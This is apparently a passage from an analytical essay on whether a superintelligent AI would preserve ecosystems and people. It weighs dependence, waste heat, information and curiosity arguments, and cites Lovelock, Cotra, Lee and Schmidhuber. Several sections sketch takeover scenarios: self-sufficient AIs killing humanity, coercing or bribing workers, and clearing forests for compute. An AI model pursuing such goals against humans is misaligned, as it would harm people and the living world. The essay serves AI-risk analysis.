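The New World screwworm is a fly that lays its eggs in the wounds of warm-blooded animals, and its larvae eat the living flesh. *Deliberate extinction by genome modification* (Kaebnick, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes how governments removed it from North America. Workers reared flies, sterilized them with radiation and released them from planes in vast numbers, so that most wild females mated with sterile males and produced no offspring.

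The method becomes more effective as the population shrinks. Suppose an area has 1,000 fertile males and 1,000 females, and planes release 9,000 sterile males in each generation. If all males are equally likely to mate, a tenth of the females breed. If each of those leaves four daughters and four sons, the next generation has 400 females. The sterile males now outnumber the fertile ones by more than 22 to one, so the generation after that has about 68 females, and the next has about two.

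The fly survives across most of South America, where this would probably cost too much. A gene drive could be cheaper. A parent normally passes a given copy of a gene to half of its offspring, but a gene drive raises that to nearly all of them, so it could spread a trait that kills females through a wild population until the population collapsed. The question has become more pressing because the screwworm has returned to Texas, which has roughly 13 million cattle (Prindle Institute, 2026).

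Kaebnick and colleagues include ethicists, ecologists and conservation biologists, who are probably more attached to species than most people are. Most of them still found the case for wiping out the screwworm compelling, because the screwworm causes great suffering and threatens livestock, and the limited research suggests that ecosystems can do without it. They conclude that species have high but not absolute value.

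Their reasoning about other animals shows how much these judgements depend on the species. The mosquitoes that carry malaria help to kill more than half a million people a year, and the authors think the argument for eliminating them may be even stronger than the one for eliminating the screwworm. But the authors would rather eliminate only the malaria parasite, because that would be enough to end the disease.

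They are more protective of rats and mice. They reject using a gene drive to remove these rodents from islands where rare birds are threatened if it carries more than a negligible risk of killing off the rodents worldwide. Suppose the drive would save ten bird species and had a 1% chance of eliminating the black rat everywhere. An agent that only wanted the largest number of species would use it, since the expected gain is ten species and the expected loss is a hundredth of one. People who refuse must be following another principle, such as a stricter rule against causing an extinction than against allowing one.

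These examples support Yudkowsky and Soares on the main point, that the human wish to preserve nature is mixed up with other values. Kaebnick and colleagues suspect that a dislike of parasites influences people's judgements. They note that conservationists have removed parasites such as the condor louse from the endangered animals they were trying to save, even though the parasites depended on those animals. But the examples also show more restraint than the funding figures do. Kaebnick and colleagues think even a flesh-eating fly deserves a serious defence, and The Hastings Center's *The Existential Possibilities for Genome Modification of Species* adds that economic interest alone wouldn't justify its extinction.

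### Humanity is not a single agent

A defender of convergence can reply that humanity never decided to deplete nature. Billions of people and about 200 governments made separate decisions, often about resources none of them controlled, so the outcome may be one nobody wanted. The British planners can't stop anyone from clearing the Amazon. A single agent in charge of the whole planet wouldn't have this problem, so humanity's failures would be weak evidence of how it would act.

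This is a good reply to the argument from extinction rates. The sei whale recovered after governments agreed to stop hunting it, as one would expect if the obstacle had been a lack of coordination. The British assessment is also weak evidence against the idea that a unified and patient agent would protect what it needs, because the UK is only one of many agents involved.

The reply does much less to explain which species people favour. A coordination problem doesn't explain why a single donor gives to pandas and ignores frogs, or why a federal agency lets popularity outweigh its own priority list, though an agency is itself made up of people with different aims. Unity makes an agent better at getting what it wants, but doesn't determine what it wants. If everyone on Earth agreed on a plan for nature, they would probably stop a good deal of waste, but they might also eradicate the screwworm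 within a few years.

Anyone who discounts humanity's failures as evidence about a single agent, because humanity isn't one, should also discount its parks and hunting bans. Billions of people are also not independent tests of what intelligence leads to, because they share an evolutionary history and much of their culture. A fondness for animals common to all of them could come from that history or culture. Even humans disagree about how to value other species. Kaebnick and colleagues contrast Western conservationists who hold that all species have equal intrinsic value with some traditions of African thought that rank living things.

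### An AI that learned to care about nature

An AI might still learn the human preference for preserving nature from its training data, since people often write about forests and whales as worth keeping. It would then value nature for its own sake, rather than because it had concluded that preserving nature served its own interests.

Such a value could outlast the machine's dependence on the forest. The pi machine protects its island's forest only while the four premises hold, whereas a machine that valued forests would have a reason to keep this one even after building a reservoir that took few resources. But the value would be more fragile in another way, because whether a machine acquired it would depend on the details of training, and a model that had learned to write movingly about forests wouldn't necessarily have learned to value them.

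The strength of the preference matters too. In the earlier example, clearing the forest gained the pi machine 10 trillion digits a year after accounting for replacements. The machine would keep the forest if it also valued having it standing at 12 trillion digits a year, but at 8 trillion it would clear the forest even though its preference for keeping it was real.

Some people who think about AI risk are more hopeful, and argue that an AI might leave Earth alone even if it were just slightly kind. Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that could collect most of the rest would give up almost nothing by sparing the planet.

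Whether a slight preference for nature would protect life on Earth depends on how the AI values additional resources. If it values every digit of pi equally, it will compare the digits it could get from Earth with the value it places on life there, however many digits it already has, and a slight preference may well lose. If instead each doubling of its resources adds the same amount to its score, giving up one part in 2.2 billion lowers that score by less than a billionth of what a doubling adds, and almost any fondness for nature would outweigh the loss. Timing also matters, because an AI that hasn't yet left Earth gets nearly all its resources from the planet.

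Trade might save nature even if the AI had no such fondness. People who kept a little bargaining power or a small share of the world's resources could use it to protect some forests. Some writers extend the idea to distant civilizations that might reward an AI for sparing life. In either case, someone has to care about nature and have something to offer that is easier for the AI to trade for than to take or do without.

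An AI that did care about nature might not preserve it as it is. Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether people with unlimited technology would leave the screwworm unchanged. Such people might at least give its larvae an anaesthetic for the host, or alter the fly so that it laid its eggs in plants. An AI's wish to preserve people could be just as selective. If it found some human states of mind abhorrent, it might keep a new breed of humans without music or loneliness. It could also keep a forest's birdsong and the tall trees that people write about, but remove the parasites, which make up a large share of the species there.

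## What would an artificial optimizer need from the living world?

An AI that placed no value on nature for its own sake would preserve it only if nature were useful. In *Novacene* (2019), James Lovelock argued that AI systems would find it useful. He expected them to become thousands and then millions of times more intelligent than people, but he thought they would need a cool planet and that only living things could provide one.

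This is a version of the dependence argument for machines, so it relies on the first and third premises, which are that the machines need a living environment to achieve their goals and that no substitute takes fewer resources.

### Would machines need life to keep cool?

The Sun gives out about 20% more heat than it did 3.5 billion years ago. According to *What Can We Learn from James Lovelock’s latest book Novacene*, Lovelock thought this was enough to heat the Earth's surface to 50 °C, and credited living things with preventing it. Plants, for instance, remove carbon dioxide, a greenhouse gas, from the air. Euronews (2019) reports his view that neither people nor machines can tolerate more than about 50 °C, which gives both a reason to protect whatever keeps the planet below that temperature. The MIT Press Reader's *Gaia’s Fever* adds that an asteroid or a volcano could kill so much life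 that the survivors might be unable to stop the planet from overheating.

In *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs*, a book extract, Lovelock (2020) wrote that the machines would need people and the whole organic world "initially at least". He hoped that both could enjoy "a peaceful retirement" during the first stage of a transition to inorganic life. So even if he was right, the machines' need for living things might be temporary.

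The 50 °C limit is doubtful. Processors in ordinary computers often run at 70 or 80 °C, and engineers can cool a machine in hot surroundings by using more energy. A hotter planet would increase the energy needed for computing, but it would kill most animals long before it stopped the machines.

Machines could also cool the planet without relying on living things. Lovelock expected the cyborgs to use other kinds of geoengineering as well as preserving life, according to The Economist's *Cyborgs will save humanity, says James Lovelock*. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) puts the heating from human greenhouse gases at 2.7 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Mirrors in orbit could cancel that by blocking about 1.1% of the sunlight the Earth receives. Whether mirrors would take fewer resources than forests depends on the resources needed to launch them, which would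 probably fall as the machines improved. If forests took fewer, the machines could cover the land with just a few species of fast-growing trees.

Lovelock also doubted that the machines would care about the distant future. In Discover's *At 100, James Lovelock Has New Ideas About Gaia and Earth’s Future*, he said that cyborgs would think at least 10,000 times faster than people, and might not worry about the Sun overheating the Earth because it would seem unbelievably far away. An hour would feel like more than a year to such a machine. If it discounted the future by 1% for every year it experienced, a benefit one month away would have less than a four-thousandth of the weight of the same benefit now. A machine that discounted this way would have little reason to maintain a climate for the next century, though a machine could instead discount by calendar time, or not at all.

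### Heat from the machines themselves

Nearly all the energy a machine uses turns into heat. People use about 20 terawatts, or 0.04 watts per square metre averaged over the Earth's surface. If machines used a hundred times as much from sources such as nuclear power, they would add 4 watts per square metre, more than greenhouse gases do today.

Balbi and Lingam estimate the resulting warming from the balance between the heat the Earth receives and the heat it radiates. The Earth absorbs about 238 watts of sunlight per square metre, and its average surface temperature is about 288 kelvin, or 15 °C. A surface radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature in kelvin, so an extra Q watts per square metre warms the Earth by

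288 × [(1 + Q/238)^(1/4) − 1] degrees.

| Energy use compared with today | Added heat (watts per square metre) | Warming |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 4 | 1.2 °C |
| 500 times | 20 | 6 °C |
| 1,000 times | 40 | 11 °C |
| 3,500 times | 140 | 35 °C |

Balbi and Lingam cite models in which a rapid warming of about 6 °C could make the world's biodiversity collapse, because species that could stand the heat would lose others they rely on. Lovelock's limit for machines, an average temperature of 50 °C, requires 35 °C of warming. So the machines' energy use could grow sevenfold from the level that threatens most species before it reached the level he thought threatened machines. If their energy use doubled every year, that would take less than three years. The formula is very simple, and Balbi and Lingam think it probably underestimates the warming because it leaves out further changes to the climate.

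*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) calls waste heat a hard limit that efficiency can't bypass. A more efficient pi machine would compute more digits while producing the same amount of heat. But if its energy use kept growing, it would eventually have to stop, move its computers into space, or block some sunlight.

Living things can't do much about this problem. If plants removed all the greenhouse gas that people have added, they would offset 2.7 watts per square metre, or the heat from about 67 times today's energy use. Removing much more would starve the plants of carbon dioxide. The heat limit therefore gives a machine much more reason to restrain its own growth on Earth than to keep a forest, though that restraint might spare many species by accident.

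### Sunlight and land

Solar panels add less heat than nuclear power, because most of the sunlight they collect would have warmed the ground anyway. In Balbi and Lingam's ideal case, with perfectly black panels that waste nothing, the extra heat is only 30% of the energy collected. Real panels do worse because they convert only part of the light. But panels compete directly with plants for land.

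If a site receives an average of 200 watts of sunlight per square metre over day and night, a typical crop stores perhaps 1% of that energy. A power station that burns the crop might turn 35% of the stored energy into electricity, which leaves 0.7 watts per square metre. Solar panels convert about 20% of the light that reaches them, so panels covering half the site, with gaps between the rows, yield 20 watts per square metre, nearly 30 times as much as the crop. These figures are approximate, but better crops wouldn't close so large a gap. An agent that wants electricity has no reason to get it from plants, and it gains a lot by replacing them with panels.

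The machine might start with deserts, which are sunny and need no clearing. At 20 watts per square metre, panels supplying 20 terawatts would occupy about a million square kilometres, less than 1% of the world's land. Panels covering the Sahara could supply nine times as much. Supplying 2,000 terawatts would take two thirds of all land, including most of the forests. Panels in space or nuclear reactors would reduce the need for land, though waste heat from reactors would again be a problem.

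### Which other needs run through living things?

Suppose the pi machine has outgrown its island and now runs in data centres around the world. It needs electricity, replacement chips, cooling, repairs, and sites safe from floods and landslides. The table shows how living things help provide these today and what could do so instead.

| Need | What living things provide now | Would a few species be enough? | Possible replacement |
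|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Workers run the grid, and forests steady rivers that feed dams | Mostly: people, their crops and some trees | Robots, solar panels, reactors |
| Chips | Workers run mines, refineries and chip factories | Yes: people and their crops | Automated mines and factories |
| Cooling | Forests keep rivers flowing in dry months, and plants take up carbon dioxide | Probably, unless conditions change | Reservoirs, seawater, radiators, mirrors in orbit |
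| Repair | People diagnose faults and replace parts | Yes: people and their crops | Robots |
| Stable sites | Roots hold slopes, and reefs and mangroves weaken waves | Often | Retaining walls, sea walls, moving elsewhere |

Human labour is the most important living contribution to all of these, except perhaps stable sites. Forests and reefs usually save money, but data centres already operate in places that have neither. Nobody has built a data centre that could keep making its own chips and replacing its parts without people.

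A machine that depended completely on people would also depend on the species that feed them, but it could still have little use for most wild species. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has guessed that today's AIs need tens of millions of people to sustain them. If the number were fifty million, that would be about 0.6% of the world's population, and feeding them would take roughly 0.6% of the world's farming. That farming would need staple crops, soil organisms and some pollinators, but the research on bees showed that a small share of a region's species can do most of the pollinating.

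The amateur essay *Instrumental Convergence and human extinction* draws a more hopeful conclusion. It describes an AI that aims to learn and grow and realizes it lives in symbiosis with people and other organisms. They supply it with information and maintain the system that keeps it running, so the AI tries to prevent nuclear war and engineered pandemics. The essay compares this with farming, in which people protected their prey instead of hunting it to extinction.

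The comparison with farming better supports the opposite view. Farmers greatly increased the numbers of cattle and chickens, and cleared the habitats of many other animals to do it. One reader of the essay replied that battery hens are also in a relationship that requires their survival, and asked what an AI would gain from people once robots could repair it.

The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge gave two further reasons, according to a writer who interviewed him for a book on advanced AI. The first was that dependencies on life are very hard to remove completely. Vinge compared life to software whose parts call on one another in so many places that a programmer struggles to remove any of them. The second was that people are a kind of backup, because they would rebuild the machines if all of them disappeared.

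A backup is only useful to an agent if it serves the agent's goal. The pi machine would gain nothing from people who rebuilt computers and used them for other purposes. It could leave people instructions, but copies of its own software, with robots to run them, would be more reliable. If it kept people as a backup, it could keep a small number on farms. Vinge's point about hidden dependencies is stronger, since it applies to soil fungi as much as to people, and a machine might not know which dependencies matter.

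### How soon could machines manage without people?

In January 2026 Cotra proposed a milestone she calls a self-sufficient AI population, which AIs would reach if they could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely after every human had suddenly died. They would need robots to maintain power stations and buildings, mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build more robots. They would also have to cope with hazards such as geomagnetic storms and their own pollution. AIs clearly can't do this today, but Cotra thinks they might within five years and more likely than not will within ten. Until then, she argues, AIs that killed everyone would also destroy themselves.

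In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagree about how soon AI could become self-sufficient. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, puts the chance of this happening within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. He became cautious after watching delivery robots. Six years ago, he saw wheeled robots reliably carrying lunches along pavements and expected them to be everywhere soon. The company behind them has grown a great deal, but most places still don't have them.

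Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about whether robots lack good brains or good bodies. Factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, and Cotra thinks better AI would make those bodies far more useful. Lee replies that human hands are full of touch sensors and can heal, whereas a robot whose elbow motor fails every week would cost too much to repair. He also worries about tacit knowledge. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, the rest of humanity would still have the machines and the textbooks, but might take decades to restart the factories. Cotra expects companies to train AIs on such work because automating it would be profitable, and more capable AIs to learn unfamiliar tasks quickly by trial and error.

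Even if factories made 10,000 humanoid robots this year and doubled their output every year, the total would take about 13 years to reach 100 million, assuming none broke down. Cotra's ten-year forecast doesn't depend entirely on robots like these, since she thinks a superintelligent AI might instead design tiny machines that reproduce like bacteria. But that possibility is much harder to check against past experience.

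People could stay necessary for a long time to do the last few tasks left to automate. Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of a job and hire someone for the rest, and since mines and cables are spread around the world, those workers would be too. He thinks the machines would still need far more than thousands of people at that stage. Cotra finds it plausible that thousands would be enough, alongside millions of robots. An AI could coerce or bribe a few thousand people much more easily than tens of millions, so the difference matters for human safety. It matters less for wild species, because feeding even tens of millions of people would take only a small amount of farmland.

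### When capital grows quickly

Under Clark's rule, an owner keeps a living resource only if it pays as well as other investments. An AI that could use robots to build factories that make more robots might earn far more than a fishing company can.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough note from an organisation that researches advanced AI, estimates that robots could at first double in number about once a year if AI directed them as well as skilled people direct their own bodies. American manufacturers produce goods worth about half their physical capital each year, which suggests a doubling time of about two years. Running factories day and night under better management might halve that. The note suggests that later technology could shorten doubling times to days or weeks, by analogy with how fast rats and fruit flies multiply. The most recent doubling of the world's robots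 took six years, which, like Lee's worries about repairs, is a reason to doubt a fast start.

A doubling time of one year is a return of 100% a year. If a forest provides services worth a million digits a year forever, those services are worth about 33 million digits today at a discount rate of 3%, but only one million at 100%. At the higher rate, the machine would clear the forest if the timber and land were worth slightly more than a single year of services. Damage in the distant future would hardly count. If the river silted up in thirty years, the machine could cover a loss of a billion digits by setting aside one digit now, provided its investments kept doubling.

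They couldn't keep doubling for thirty years on Earth. By the heat calculation above, energy use that doubled every year would push the average temperature past 50 °C in about twelve years. Growth would have to slow down or move into space, and the machine might then value a slow-growing forest more. But expecting this slowdown would barely change its decision today. If the return fell to 1% after twelve years, all the forest's services from then on would add only about 2% to its present value. By the time growth slowed, the machine might already have cleared the forest and driven some of its species extinct.

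The calculation changes if the service becomes more valuable as the machine grows. Suppose every data centre needs water that only the forest can regulate. When the number of data centres doubles, so does the value of the water, which cancels the effect of discounting. A fast-growing agent would protect a service like that very carefully, but it would also have a growing reason to find a substitute and more robots to build one.

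### Would machines make the Earth hostile to life?

Forrest Landry, a philosopher, and Remmelt Ellen, who writes about AI safety, argue that machines able to maintain and reproduce themselves would evolve towards expansion. They think this would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable and destroy all life, even if the machines' designers had given them good goals. Their theory is called *Substrate Needs Convergence*, where a substrate is the material something is made of. According to *The Control Problem*, Ellen learned the technical argument from Landry. *On the Possibility of Impossibility of AGI Long Term Safety* summarizes Landry's own dialogue on the subject, *No People as Pets*.

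*What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a summary that Ellen checked, sets out the reasoning in nine steps. It treats a superintelligent AI as a population of parts, such as programs, chips and factories. No system can predict everything that its parts will do, especially while it repairs and redesigns them. Some parts will happen to behave in ways that help them spread. For example, a factory program that orders a few more spares than it needs may survive shortages better than others and so become more common. Over time, this selection favours parts that promote their own growth over parts that serve the AI's original goals.

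Ellen points out that making silicon chips involves temperatures above 1,400 °C, while computation works best in the cold, and living bodies can stand neither. If parts that create good conditions for hardware keep spreading, Ellen and Landry expect conditions to drift beyond what living things can survive.

The most disputed step is the claim that no AI could control this process. Suppose the number of unwanted parts grows by 10% a year. It shrinks if inspections remove 20% of them each year, but doubles in about 16 years if inspections remove only 5%. Landry and Ellen have to show that removal will always fall behind growth eventually. A reader of the summary objected that people run complicated systems with very low failure rates, that backups can cancel errors before they build up, and that a more intelligent system should be better at both. Defenders answered that most reliable systems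 don't keep rewriting themselves, and that the dangerous errors are the ones nobody thought to look for. They cited the Boeing aircraft that lost a door panel in flight despite many layers of checks.

That answer shows that control can fail, but not that it must fail everywhere and forever. The summary claims only that the argument is plausible, and leaves proof of this step to other work. The claim about physical needs is also weaker than it looks. A chip factory can keep a furnace at 1,400 °C while grass grows outside the building. Oxygen corrodes metal, so machines might do better in air without it, but painting steel is far cheaper than changing the atmosphere. Cheap substitutes undermine both the argument that machines need living things and the argument that machines need to get rid of them.

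Another critic objected that the machines could expand into the rest of the solar system. Ellen replied that the theory is about side effects that no machine plans or tracks, so a better place to live wouldn't prevent them. The reply works only if many machines stay on Earth.

One part of the argument still holds despite these objections. People have some reason to stop before they ruin the environment, because they would suffer too. According to the summary, an AI made of different materials lacks this restraint. This could be a problem even if machines don't prefer a lifeless planet. If they can work in conditions that would kill a forest, they have no reason of their own to notice when the climate moves beyond what the forest can tolerate.

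### The case for caution

Defenders of the dependence argument can reply that a machine wouldn't know everything it needed. This reply combines Vinge's point about dependencies with the Ehrlichs' comparison of species to rivets. In *Epistle to the Successor*, Chakrabarti (2025) addressed a letter to future AIs, giving reasons to preserve people and the ecosystems that sustain them without assuming that human interests come first.

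Suppose clearing the world's remaining forests would raise the pi machine's output by 2%, but the machine estimates a 10% chance that doing so would destroy something it needs to keep working. The expected loss is about five times the gain, so it should leave the forests alone. Greater intelligence strengthens this reasoning at first, because a more intelligent machine is better at imagining how it might be wrong.

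But the machine could also test for hidden dependencies by building a site with no living support, perhaps in a sealed desert facility, and seeing whether anything goes wrong. Suppose a dependency has a 20% chance of showing up in each year of the test. After eight years without trouble, the machine should put the chance that one exists at less than 2%, which is low enough to justify clearing the forests. If the chance of it showing up were only 1% a year, reaching the same confidence would take about 170 years.

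The machine would therefore stay cautious longest about dependencies that take a long time to detect. It would also stay cautious longer about effects on the whole planet, because it could test a hundred sealed sites at once to learn whether it needs soil fungi, but it has only one Earth on which to test what happens to the climate without forests. A working colony on the Moon or in orbit would remove much of the protection this caution gives the living world, because the machine could then keep computing even if the Earth's climate collapsed.

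## Would a superintelligent AI keep ecosystems for the information in them?

A machine that could run indefinitely on the Moon could operate without the Earth's forests, but it might still have reason to study them. According to the information argument, almost any superintelligent AI would keep ecosystems because more knowledge helps with almost any goal.

### Why data might be worth more to a smarter agent

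Daniel Farber, writing on Legal Planet, starts from the principle that a resource becomes more valuable as its owner gets better at using it. Oil became much more valuable once people could burn it in engines as well as lamps. A forest contains the DNA of everything in it, the processes by which DNA builds bodies, and all the ways those bodies affect one another. Farber thinks an AI could search this for chemical reactions to use in industry, or for lessons about complex systems that would help it redesign itself. Even an AI with no present use for the data would see that it might need them later. Farber calls this speculation, but all it assumes about the AI is that it is very intelligent.

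*Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains why the data might be hard to replace. It treats learning as compression, meaning that an agent that understands a pattern can describe many observations briefly. To improve its compressed description of the world, an agent has to encounter patterns it doesn't already know. The essay argues that simulations can't supply these, because a simulation only works out the consequences of what the agent has put into it. Stars and gas planets are fairly simple, so life on Earth and human civilization are the richest known source of new patterns.

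The essay is mainly about saving people, but much of its reasoning also applies to forests. It describes a paperclip-making AI that expects to meet a screwdriver-making rival spreading through space. Any pattern on Earth might help it win that contest, so it has a reason to keep them all. It also has a reason to interfere as little as possible, since data from a system it had altered would partly reflect its own influence. The essay suggests that such an AI would expand into space, spare the Earth, and leave something behind to observe it.

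Using knowledge also doesn't use it up. Suppose the pi machine computes 100,000 trillion digits a year worldwide, and clearing one island's forest would add 10 trillion. If an enzyme in the forest led to a cooling method that raised output everywhere by 0.1%, the machine would gain 100 trillion digits a year. Each discovery is worth more as the machine grows, while the land under the forest stays the same size.

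Morris (2025), in *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)*, extends the argument to minds that an AI can't yet understand. The paper relies on a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson, in which Mary has spent her life in a black and white room and learned all the science of colour. When she first sees a blue sky, she still seems to learn what blue looks like. If experience provides such knowledge, an AI couldn't check from the outside whether its own experiences gave it the same insights as human ones. Morris concludes that a rational AI would preserve people as a precaution, unless they threatened its existence. If bats have experiences, similar reasoning might apply to them.

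### Would curiosity protect living things?

The AI discussed so far wants knowledge only as a means to other goals. *maximal curiousity is not useful*, another online essay, contrasts this with the curiosity of a child who loves dinosaurs. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has proposed making an AI safe by giving it something like that curiosity. Man of Many quotes him as saying that an AI that wanted to understand the universe would be unlikely to annihilate humans, "because we are an interesting part of the universe". He later said that humanity was probably more interesting than all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system combined, according to Fortune (2023). He also compared the AI's attitude to the way people protect chimpanzees. That comparison is not very reassuring, since people are the main reason chimpanzees are endangered.

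In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed making a machine curious by rewarding it whenever it finds a shorter way to describe what it has observed, in proportion to the number of bits saved. Such a machine would get no reward from a dark room, where there is nothing left to learn, or from a screen of random noise, which is detailed but has no pattern to find. The reward from any data would end once the machine stopped getting better at compressing them.

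Schmidhuber himself applies this to living things. In The Hindu's *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), he predicted that AIs would be very interested in people until they understood life and civilization. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Juergen Schmidhuber*, he added that "once they understand it, they lose interest", and would then care mostly about other AIs. He thinks this indifference would give people some protection, because the AIs would leave for the rest of the solar system, where there is far more sunlight. According to the show notes for another interview, on VoiceRank, he takes a more hopeful view, that AI scientists would be motivated to protect life.

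Indifference doesn't protect anything that is in the way. In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Schmidhuber pointed out that being smarter than ants doesn't make people kill them. But builders who clear a site kill the ants there without thinking about them. He told The Hindu that there are still lots of frogs, but conceded that people have exterminated many species by accident.

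An agent that is curious about living things can still harm them. In Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, Scott Alexander replied to Musk that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that this usually turns out badly for the flies. Curiosity has also preserved a great deal of the flies' genetic variety, and even created some, because laboratories keep tens of thousands of strains of a single species. But these flies live in vials, so keeping them doesn't require preserving their habitat. Scientists have even emptied ecosystems deliberately to study them. In the 1960s the ecologists Daniel Simberloff and Edward O. Wilson fumigated several tiny mangrove islands in Florida, killing the insects and spiders, to watch how new ones arrived.

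An AI also might not be curious in this sense. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares note that chess programs win without feeling any drive to win. They expect a superintelligence could likewise test hypotheses and learn about the world without anything like fascination.

### How much of the information would be useful?

An agent that wants knowledge only as a means has no use for a fact that could never change what it does. The pi machine might use a forest enzyme to build better computers, but it is hard to see how the courtship of a particular beetle would help it compute digits. The complexity essay argues that greater intelligence helps with any goal and that new patterns increase intelligence. Even if both claims are true, most patterns could add too little intelligence to be worth the land needed to preserve them.

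Farber's principle also has exceptions. The technology that made petroleum more valuable made whale oil nearly worthless, because people no longer needed it for light. An AI might get better at analyzing a forest's chemistry but also better at designing molecules from scratch. The forest becomes more valuable only if the first skill adds more to its value than the second takes away.

A possible rival in space gives a paperclip maker reasons both to keep ecosystems and to clear them. Even an unlikely discovery from an ecosystem is worth something, since it might decide the contest. But a paperclip maker that expects a fight also needs factories, and if its factories can double in number every year, leaving land unused puts it further behind.

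An AI may eventually learn all it can from even a useful forest. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) asked whether a system can predict how much it has left to learn. They measured a piece of data by the length of the shortest program that produces it within a given running time. Allowing more time sometimes reveals a much shorter program, which they count as a breakthrough. They proved that the chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially as the gap since the last one grows, and they found the same trend in experiments with three simple kinds of computer.

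A similar decline might eventually give the pi machine reason to clear the island's forest. Suppose each year of study has a 1% chance of revealing something like the cooling method, and that such a discovery would add 100 trillion digits a year for a century. If the machine values later digits as much as earlier ones, a year of study is worth 100 trillion digits on average. Postponing the clearing for a year loses only 10 trillion, so the machine should keep the forest. But if the chance halves with every five years that pass without a discovery, it falls below the break-even point of 0.1% after about 17 years. Herrmann and Schmidhuber's proof concerns fixed data, whereas a living forest keeps producing new data, so the real decline could be slower.

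Morris's argument has a problem whether or not human experience affects what people say and do. If it does, an AI can test whether its models predict their behaviour. Otherwise, an AI that only wants to reach its goals has little to gain from that experience. Morris could reply that people may have insights they haven't expressed yet, which no test of past behaviour would reveal. That is a reason to keep some people, but a weaker reason to keep most wild species, since an AI has even less access to whatever a bat knows.

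### Could a copy replace the forest?

Schmidhuber advises builders of learning machines, "If you can store the data, do not throw it away!" This supports keeping the information that a forest contains, but not necessarily the forest itself. He estimated that a person's senses take in about 100,000 bits a second over a lifetime of at most three billion seconds. The total is at most about 300 trillion bits, or 38 terabytes, which fits on two large hard drives.

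Genomes take up even less space. Each letter of DNA needs two bits, so a genome with a billion letters needs about a quarter of a gigabyte. If the world has 8.7 million species of plants, animals, fungi and other complex organisms, and their genomes average that length, one genome from each would fill about 110 drives of 20 terabytes each. An AI could keep finding new patterns in this collection as its computing power grew, so Farber's principle that data gain value as their user gets smarter applies to a copy as well as to the living forest.

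In the two-period example with the shrub, clearing yields 5 a period, the shrub has a 20% chance of being worth 40, and waiting brings 12 on average. If the owner can spend 1 to store everything useful about the shrub before clearing the land, clearing and storing brings 5 + 5 + 8 − 1 = 17 on average, compared with 12 from waiting. A perfect copy removes the quasi-option value of waiting, because the owner can clear the forest without losing anything they might want back.

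If the copy preserves only part of the shrub's value, the advantage shrinks.

| Share of the shrub's value that the copy preserves | Clear and store | Wait, then decide |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 17 | 12 |
| 75% | 15 | 12 |
| 50% | 13 | 12 |
| 37.5% | 12 | 12 |
| 25% | 11 | 12 |

A mediocre copy is enough here only because the shrub isn't worth very much. If the shrub had a 20% chance of being worth 400, waiting would bring 84, and the copy would have to preserve about 94% of the shrub's value to do better. Farber can reasonably reply that if greater intelligence makes living things much more valuable as data, a copy also has to preserve more of that value.

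### What people can store now

Reading genomes is already cheap. The first human genome took more than a decade and cost billions of dollars, but laboratories can now read one for less than $1,000. In 2018 the Earth BioGenome Project, an international effort to sequence all known complex organisms, estimated that sequencing 1.5 million species would cost about $4.7 billion, or roughly $3,100 each. At that price, 8.7 million species would cost about $27 billion. The actual cost would probably be higher, because scientists haven't described most of those species and would have to find them first.

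But nobody can turn a file of DNA letters back into a bat. Cryobanks, which store living cells at very low temperatures, preserve more. In 2020, scientists cloned a black-footed ferret, an endangered American animal, from cells frozen in 1988. They needed a domestic ferret, a close living relative, to carry the clone. A clone of the extinct Pyrenean ibex, born to a goat in 2003, died within minutes. Ordinary seed banks can't store the seeds of many rainforest trees, because those seeds die when they dry out.

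A superintelligent AI could probably overcome many of these limits. It might, for example, build artificial wombs or store whole seedlings. It would have more difficulty with information that was never in the cells. Young animals learn some songs, migration routes and feeding places from older ones, and this knowledge disappears if every adult dies. The AI could film the adults first, but it wouldn't know which behaviour to look for, and some behaviour might occur only in a severe drought.

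Interactions are harder still to record. A forest with 1,000 species has 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million possible groups of three. Most of these probably don't matter, but the AI would have to find the ones that do. A living forest would also let the AI investigate questions that came up later. For example, it could infect a few trees to learn how they cope with a new fungus, whereas a recording would contain only what had already happened. Frozen cells also don't evolve, so an AI that kept only those would lose whatever the species might have become.

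If the AI could rebuild a patch of forest from its samples, it could run some of these experiments later. But the rebuilt patch might lack the right soil microbes or learned behaviour, and without the original to compare it to, the AI might never find out what was missing.

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI that cared about its own history might preserve human brains or keep a digital record of how people's atoms were arranged. Either would satisfy an interest in information without leaving anyone alive and well.

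### Would a small sample be enough?

An AI could also keep part of the living world and use the rest. The shrub could survive on a tenth of the forest, and clearing the other nine tenths was worth 17.4, slightly more than storing a perfect copy.

How much of a forest the AI would need to keep depends on what it wants to study. The formula that predicts a 2.6% loss of species when a forest shrinks by 10% also predicts that a tenth of the forest would keep about 56% of the species and a hundredth would keep about 32%. An AI that wanted to keep more species could scatter small reserves across places with different species.

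Frozen samples can capture most of the genetic variety within a species. If a variant makes up 1% of the copies of a gene in the population, a sample from 50 plants has about a 63% chance of including it, and a sample from 500 almost certainly will. Living populations have to be larger to keep their variety, because some variants disappear by chance in every generation. A freely breeding population of N individuals loses about 1/(2N) of its genetic variety each generation. With 50 individuals, only 37% would remain after 100 generations, compared with 90% for 500. An AI might therefore combine large frozen collections with fairly small reserves.

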